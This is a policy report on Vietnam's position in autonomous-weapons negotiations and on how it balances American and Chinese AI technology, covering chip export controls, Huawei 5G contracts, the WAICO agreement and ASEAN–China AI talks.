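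Vietnam did not join a more pointed statement in September 2025. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, with Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand associating themselves as observer states. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the group considered the draft elements under discussion in Geneva a sufficient basis for negotiations. Thailand, like Vietnam, is an ASEAN member that is not a party to the convention, so Vietnam could also have joined the statement as an observer.

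The clearest call for a treaty with any Vietnamese connection comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, which has asked for a "legally binding international instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Vietnam is a member and has not publicly distanced itself from that position. But membership is weak evidence of Vietnam's own policy, because India is also a member and it voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained on the 2024 one. Human Rights Watch named India among the military powers that have repeatedly blocked negotiations in Geneva.

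ASEAN has been more cautious than the Non-Aligned Movement. Its defence ministers agreed on a joint statement about AI in the defence sector in February 2025, during Malaysia's year as chair. The statement promotes responsible use and the exchange of experience between armed forces, but sets no binding limits. Vietnam joined the consensus.

Vietnam may be reticent because it wants to keep its military options open. It has a long coast and a territorial dispute with China, a much stronger neighbour, so cheap autonomous drones could be attractive. The Philippines has a similar dispute and still wants a treaty, although it can also rely on its alliance with the United States. A simpler explanation is that autonomous weapons are a low priority for Vietnam's small disarmament staff, which can rely on the Non-Aligned Movement to speak. No Vietnamese official appears to have explained the choice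 in public.

### Outside the Geneva convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its five protocols each cover a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Vietnam signed the convention in April 1981 but has never ratified it. In 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons, counted 128 parties and four states that had only signed (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives the same number of parties for November 2026, so Vietnam has almost certainly not ratified since.

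Having signed the convention, Vietnam has a general duty not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, but the protocols do not bind it. Its diplomats may attend the expert group as observers and speak there, but only the parties make decisions, by consensus. If the parties agreed on a new protocol on autonomous weapons, it could apply to Vietnam only after Vietnam joined the convention, which requires accepting at least two protocols.

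This is an odd position for a country that prefers forums where every state has a seat. Vietnam is free to join, and In den Bosch used his briefing to encourage observers to accede. But Vietnam has also stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, although it has joined the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When campaigners visited in 2010, a foreign ministry official told them that Vietnam had no stocks of cluster munitions, while a defence ministry official was less clear, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster munition ban policy*. Vietnam gives up little by renouncing weapons of mass destruction, since it has none. It would fight with conventional weapons, so the defence ministry has more reason to object to bans on them. That would also be a serious obstacle to Vietnam signing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

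### The November 2026 review conference

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase was a compromise that left open whether the result would be a treaty or something voluntary. The group revised its draft after each session. The draft described which weapons it covered, separated those to prohibit from those to regulate, and listed possible limits on targets, duration and area of operation. One of the hardest points was how much human involvement to require. In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would let the requirement vary with the weapon and the setting.

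By early September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that supported negotiations on the basis of this work, including 70 parties to the convention, and 130 that favoured a binding instrument in general. The expert group then agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). He had originally wanted one concluded by the end of that year. Ziegler reported that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They settled for more talks and a commitment to develop rules by 2028 (AP, *Nations at UN talks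 on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Because of opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, it was unclear whether those rules would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Vietnam had no say in that outcome, and it will have none in what the parties decide by 2028 unless it ratifies the convention. The alternative is to negotiate through the General Assembly, where Vietnam has a vote and a majority can act. Human Rights Watch favours the Assembly because a single country can block a proposal in Geneva. It also argues that the Assembly can give more weight to ethics, human rights and regional stability. In den Bosch defended the slower Geneva route in 2025, arguing that a quick agreement with little support among the main military powers would be worth less than a later one that included them.

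A treaty without China would do little for Vietnam's security, but waiting for every major power to agree could mean no treaty at all. Vietnam has not publicly backed either approach.

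## How does Vietnam balance American and Chinese technology?

Vietnam relies on the United States for export sales and the most advanced AI chips, and on China for components, some of its network equipment, and some of the AI models its developers adapt. In 2025 it sold about $153 billion of goods to the United States, its largest export market, and bought about $186 billion from China, its largest supplier. Many of the Chinese parts go into electronics that Vietnamese factories ship to the United States, so losing either partner would damage trade with the other. On AI governance, Vietnam has signed more in its own name with China than with the United States.

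### American chips and export controls

Vietnam made the United States a comprehensive strategic partner in September 2023, when President Joe Biden visited Hanoi. China had held that top rank since 2008. In the leaders' joint statement, the United States backed Vietnam's ambitions in semiconductors and offered $2 million to start training workers for the industry. The visit also produced promises of help with Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with parts from several suppliers, which Washington promotes as an alternative to buying whole systems from China's Huawei. The technology commitments focused more on chips, skills and networks than on rules for AI.

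American chip companies have invested in Vietnam. Intel has put about $1.5 billion into a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that assembles and tests chips. Amkor opened a packaging plant near Hanoi in October 2023 and planned to invest $1.6 billion there. Neither plant gives Vietnam its own supply of AI processors, which are designed by companies such as Nvidia and mostly made in Taiwan. In 2024 the Vietnamese IT company FPT announced a $200 million AI data centre built around Nvidia's chips. That December, Nvidia agreed to open a research centre in Vietnam and bought VinBrain, a medical AI company, from the conglomerate Vingroup.

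The US government can decide whether those chips arrive. For export control, the US Commerce Department has long placed Vietnam in D:1, a group of countries that raise national security concerns. Under rules from October 2023, sellers need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a D:1 country. The department presumes that it will approve licences for Vietnam, but presumes that it will refuse them if the buyer's parent company is Chinese. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a stricter system that would have capped sales to most countries, including Vietnam. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before the caps took effect.

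Vietnam wants to leave the restricted groups altogether. When its top leader, To Lam, met President Trump at the White House in February 2026, Trump promised to have it removed, according to the Vietnamese government. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had removed it by late 2026. Approval was already the default, so removal might not bring many more chips into the country at first, but it would make supply more predictable. That matters to a company planning a data centre that will need several generations of chips.

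### Chinese networks, models and promises

Vietnam's operators left Huawei out of their early 5G networks, though the government never announced a ban. They bought mainly from Ericsson and Nokia, while Viettel, a telecoms company owned by the defence ministry, also developed its own equipment with the American chip designer Qualcomm. The apparent exclusion of Chinese suppliers ended in 2025, when they won contracts that were small for a national network. In April a consortium that included Huawei won a 5G contract worth about $23 million, and later that year ZTE won at least two antenna contracts worth over $20 million together.

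Joint statements between the two governments have supported this kind of business. In their April 2025 statement, they welcomed work between Vietnamese and Chinese companies on the "research and application of 5G technology", according to Hanoi Times. During To Lam's state visit to China a year later, the two sides signed 32 cooperation documents, according to Việt Nam News. In the joint statement from that visit, they promised more cooperation on AI, quantum technology and semiconductors, and support for digital infrastructure "including 5G and big data", VOV World reported. China also pledged to work with Vietnam on state technology systems, according to a summary by the risk analysis company RANE (2026). Vietnam wanted to sell technology to China as well as buy it, and the two sides agreed to ease access to the Chinese market for "Make in Vietnam" digital products, according to MLex's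 *China, Vietnam agree to deepen trade, supply-chain cooperation* (2026).

Chinese AI models create a looser form of dependence. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The cloud company GreenNode built GreenMind, a Vietnamese-language reasoning model, by adapting Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Nvidia offers GreenMind in its software catalogue, so a single Vietnamese product can depend on both the United States and China. Beijing could not take back a copy of Qwen that GreenNode already has, though Alibaba could stop releasing new versions. A subtler risk is that Chinese developers decide how the original model handles politically sensitive subjects, such as the South China Sea, where Vietnam and China have rival claims.

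Vietnam's laws have encouraged foreign companies to build or rent data centres locally. Alibaba has rented space from two state telecoms companies, Viettel and VNPT, and in 2024 it was planning a centre of its own. It is unclear how far that plan has progressed.

### What Vietnam has signed on AI

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *Tổ chức Hợp tác Trí tuệ nhân tạo thế giới* (Gia Bảo, 2026) lists five ASEAN states among the signatories: Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

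Vietnam missed that ceremony but signed on 31 July. Starr's report that it had stayed out was soon out of date, and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is no longer the only international AI group that Vietnam has signed up to. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Hoang Van Tuan, the chargé d'affaires at Vietnam's embassy in Beijing, signed the agreement alongside representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but Vietnam's choice of signatory may not be a sign of reluctance, since a chargé normally stands in when the ambassador is away.

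Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have now signed up to WAICO. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste are not on the list of 37 signatories in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Gia Bảo reported that Thailand's prime minister praised the new organisation in Shanghai. Thailand could evidently be polite to Beijing about WAICO without signing, so Vietnam had a real choice about whether to sign.

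WAICO suits Vietnam's stated preferences better than the OECD-linked GPAI does. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. It says WAICO claims to be open to any state, respects national sovereignty, and prioritizes training and access to AI. GPAI, by contrast, vets its applicants, partly on human rights. China has also offered 5,000 training places over five years, according to Gia Bảo. SESEC worries that members with little technology of their own could end up adopting Chinese-led standards. It is unclear whether Vietnam has ratified the agreement.

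It is less clear whether Vietnam supports China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing announced in 2023. SESEC sees WAICO as growing out of that initiative, but signing up to WAICO is not the same as endorsing the initiative. In April 2026 Vietnam and China agreed to work together within four other Chinese initiatives, on development, security, civilisation and global governance, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam, China issue joint statement on deepening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperative Partnership*. The passage on those four does not mention the AI initiative.

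| | With the United States | With China |
|---|---|---|
| Main bilateral technology text | 2023 joint statement: chips, training and networks | April 2026 joint statement: AI, chips, quantum technology, 5G and big data |
| AI governance text | 2024 leaders' statement, as one ASEAN member | WAICO agreement, in its own name |
| Technology group led by that country | Not a first signatory of Pax Silica; later entry unconfirmed | WAICO: signed in July 2026; ratification unconfirmed |

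The 2024 text in the table is a joint statement by ASEAN's leaders and the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition on AI and chip supply chains, launched in December 2025 with Singapore among its first signatories. Vietnam doesn't avoid all American-led groups. Since 2022 it has belonged to the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which covers trade and supply chains.

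Vietnam's relations with the United States and China differ more on politics than on AI. In their April 2026 statement, Vietnam and China promised to share experience in countering "colour revolutions" and "peaceful evolution", their terms for attempts to overthrow or gradually change communist rule. Both communist parties have long suspected the United States of wanting this. The same sentence of the statement commits them to safeguarding "economic and technological security". This gives Vietnam's leaders a reason other than price to trust Beijing on political control of technology, but the dispute in the South China Sea gives them a reason to distrust it.

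### The Nanning roundtable

Officials from China and all eleven ASEAN states discussed AI governance in Nanning, in southern China, on 17 September 2026. To Lam had toured a China–ASEAN centre for AI applications there in April and tried on a pair of translation glasses, as pictured in Cao, Zhang and Shi (2026), *Vietnam leader's China visit helps cement traditional ties*.

Deputy Science Minister Hoang Minh spoke for Vietnam. According to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026), he proposed three kinds of cooperation:

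- Policy dialogue would make the region's approaches to AI more compatible.
- Joint research and testing on AI safety would include sharing methods of risk assessment and experience with technical standards.
- Training and expert exchanges would cover developers, regulators and users, with particular attention to smaller companies.

All of this was to be based on equality, mutual benefit and respect for each country's sovereignty and laws. The testing would also have to take account of "data sovereignty", roughly a state's right to control data under its own law.

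Vietnam was offering China regular talks with its regulators and some access to its researchers. This is useful to Beijing, which wants its approach to AI safety to spread. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, presented the country's AI safety framework and ethics guidelines as public goods, according to 中国侨网's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026). Minh wanted the policy dialogue to draw on the ASEAN Guide instead, Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam s'engage avec la Chine et l'ASEAN* (2026) reported. Vietnam had helped approve that guide without China's involvement.

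According to the French-language account, Minh mentioned that Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement, and the national AI strategy aims to preserve "strategic autonomy". The account includes no offer of Vietnamese data, no promise to adopt Chinese standards and no commitment to buy Chinese systems.

Most of Minh's conditions would not have troubled his hosts, since China also insists on sovereignty and non-interference. His condition on data was more of a challenge to them. A China–ASEAN committee on data cooperation was launched at the meeting, under a Chinese-backed body called the World Data Organization, and Thailand's representative asked for help with designing data markets. Vietnam reportedly proposed only that countries' control over their data be respected.

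China's organisers also released an initiative on AI ethics and safety "aimed at ASEAN" at the meeting, along with safety products and industry solutions, according to Yicai's *2026中国—东盟人工智能部长圆桌会议在南宁举行* (2026). It is unclear whether Vietnam endorsed the initiative, and its attendance alone does not show that it did.

The closest American equivalent was a meeting between ASEAN representatives and US congressional and government leaders, described in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, US strengthen cooperation on AI development*. Both sides agreed that they were committed to "responsible and sustainable AI". The Americans said they were ready to support institutional development and encourage US companies to invest in Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Investment played a larger part than shared rules. Vietnam's own biggest request to Washington, made through To Lam and not through ASEAN, has been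 to be removed from the export control lists. It asked China for training and joint testing, and the United States for access to hardware. That division looks sensible, though it also reflects who took part in each set of talks, since technology regulators went to Nanning and the White House can change export rules.

### Hedging, or taking what comes?

Vietnam's "bamboo diplomacy" is usually explained as hedging, which means keeping good relations with rival powers so that neither can do too much damage by withdrawing. Its record on AI gives this explanation a good deal of support. Vietnam joined a G7-inspired group in 2024 and a Chinese-led one in 2026, and it brought in Nvidia without ruling out Huawei. It has also looked for suppliers outside the United States and China. In May 2026 it agreed with Japan on priority projects in fields including AI and semiconductors, based on a shared interest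 in economic autonomy and resilience, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日・ベトナム間における科学技術・イノベーション・デジタルトランスフォーメーション及び経済安全保障分野の優先協力事項リスト* (2026). Vietnam also wrote "strategic autonomy" into its AI strategy, which suggests that the government cares whom it depends on.

On a sceptical reading, this balance is mostly accidental. Vietnam wants fast growth and has little capital or advanced technology, so it accepts nearly every offer. Nvidia came because Vietnam has cheap, capable engineers, and Huawei because its equipment is cheap. The ministries sign whatever framework a visiting leader brings. On this view, the national AI strategy is really a development plan, with targets for skills, data and computing but no test for when a supplier becomes too risky. Vietnam did not sign the Paris and New Delhi summit texts. That fits this reading better than it fits hedging, because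 signing would have pleased several partners and had no downside.

General statements fit either reading, so the better evidence comes from cases where Vietnam had to choose.

**Network equipment.** Leaving Huawei out of early 5G looks deliberate, since its prices were attractive and neighbours such as Cambodia were willing to buy. The 2025 contracts are harder to interpret. The Huawei award came weeks after Washington announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods, and Vietnam might have been turning to China in response. But operators usually prepare such tenders for months, so the decision may well have started before the tariff. Either way, the risk of displeasing Washington did not stop the contracts, even though Vietnam badly needed a trade deal at the time.

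Undersea cables carry almost all of Vietnam's international internet traffic. In 2024, American officials urged Vietnam to avoid the Chinese builder HMN Technologies for the new cables it was planning. Japan's NEC built two cables that have since come into service there, Asia Direct Cable and SJC2, but the companies behind them had chosen NEC years earlier, so they aren't evidence that the pressure worked. The later cables would be better evidence, but it is unclear who will build them all.

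A Vietnamese data law that took effect in July 2025 restricts transfers abroad of data that the state classes as important, despite objections from American technology companies. The rules apply to Chinese companies too. The Ministry of Public Security has a large say in them, and a joint statement published by Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names it as one of the two Vietnamese ministries to hold talks with Singapore's regulators on cross-border data. The rules are the clearest sign of a strategy, but its aim is state control over data, and any balancing of America against China is incidental.

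A legal limit on foreign ownership had kept Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, out of Vietnam. In February 2025 the National Assembly allowed full foreign ownership in a trial, and a month later the government approved Starlink for up to 600,000 subscribers. Musk was then a close adviser to Trump, and Vietnam was trying to avoid tariffs, so trade pressure probably changed the decision, or at least its timing. The subscriber cap and the trial period, which runs to the end of 2030, left Vietnam a way to reverse the decision.

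Vietnam also met some US demands for tighter controls on trade with China. In 2025 it stepped up checks on Chinese goods passing through the country under false labels, and in October it issued a decree controlling trade in strategic goods, which can have both civilian and military uses. By then the United States had cut the 46% tariff to 20%. The US Supreme Court struck down those tariffs in February 2026, but the administration turned to other legal powers, so Vietnam could not assume the pressure was over.

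Pressure over chips has had less visible effect. Vietnam has a strong interest in reassuring Washington that Nvidia processors won't leak to China, which may have helped bring about the October decree. That interest didn't keep Vietnam out of WAICO, even though Xi Jinping used his speech in Shanghai to oppose the abuse of national security concerns in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

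Hedging explains Vietnam's diplomacy and data rules better than opportunism does, but opportunism seems enough to explain individual purchases. Small Chinese contracts and a non-exclusive AI organisation have not stopped Vietnam from buying American chips so far. If Washington made Chinese network equipment a reason to refuse licences, Vietnam would have to decide how much keeping both suppliers is worth, a decision it has avoided until now.
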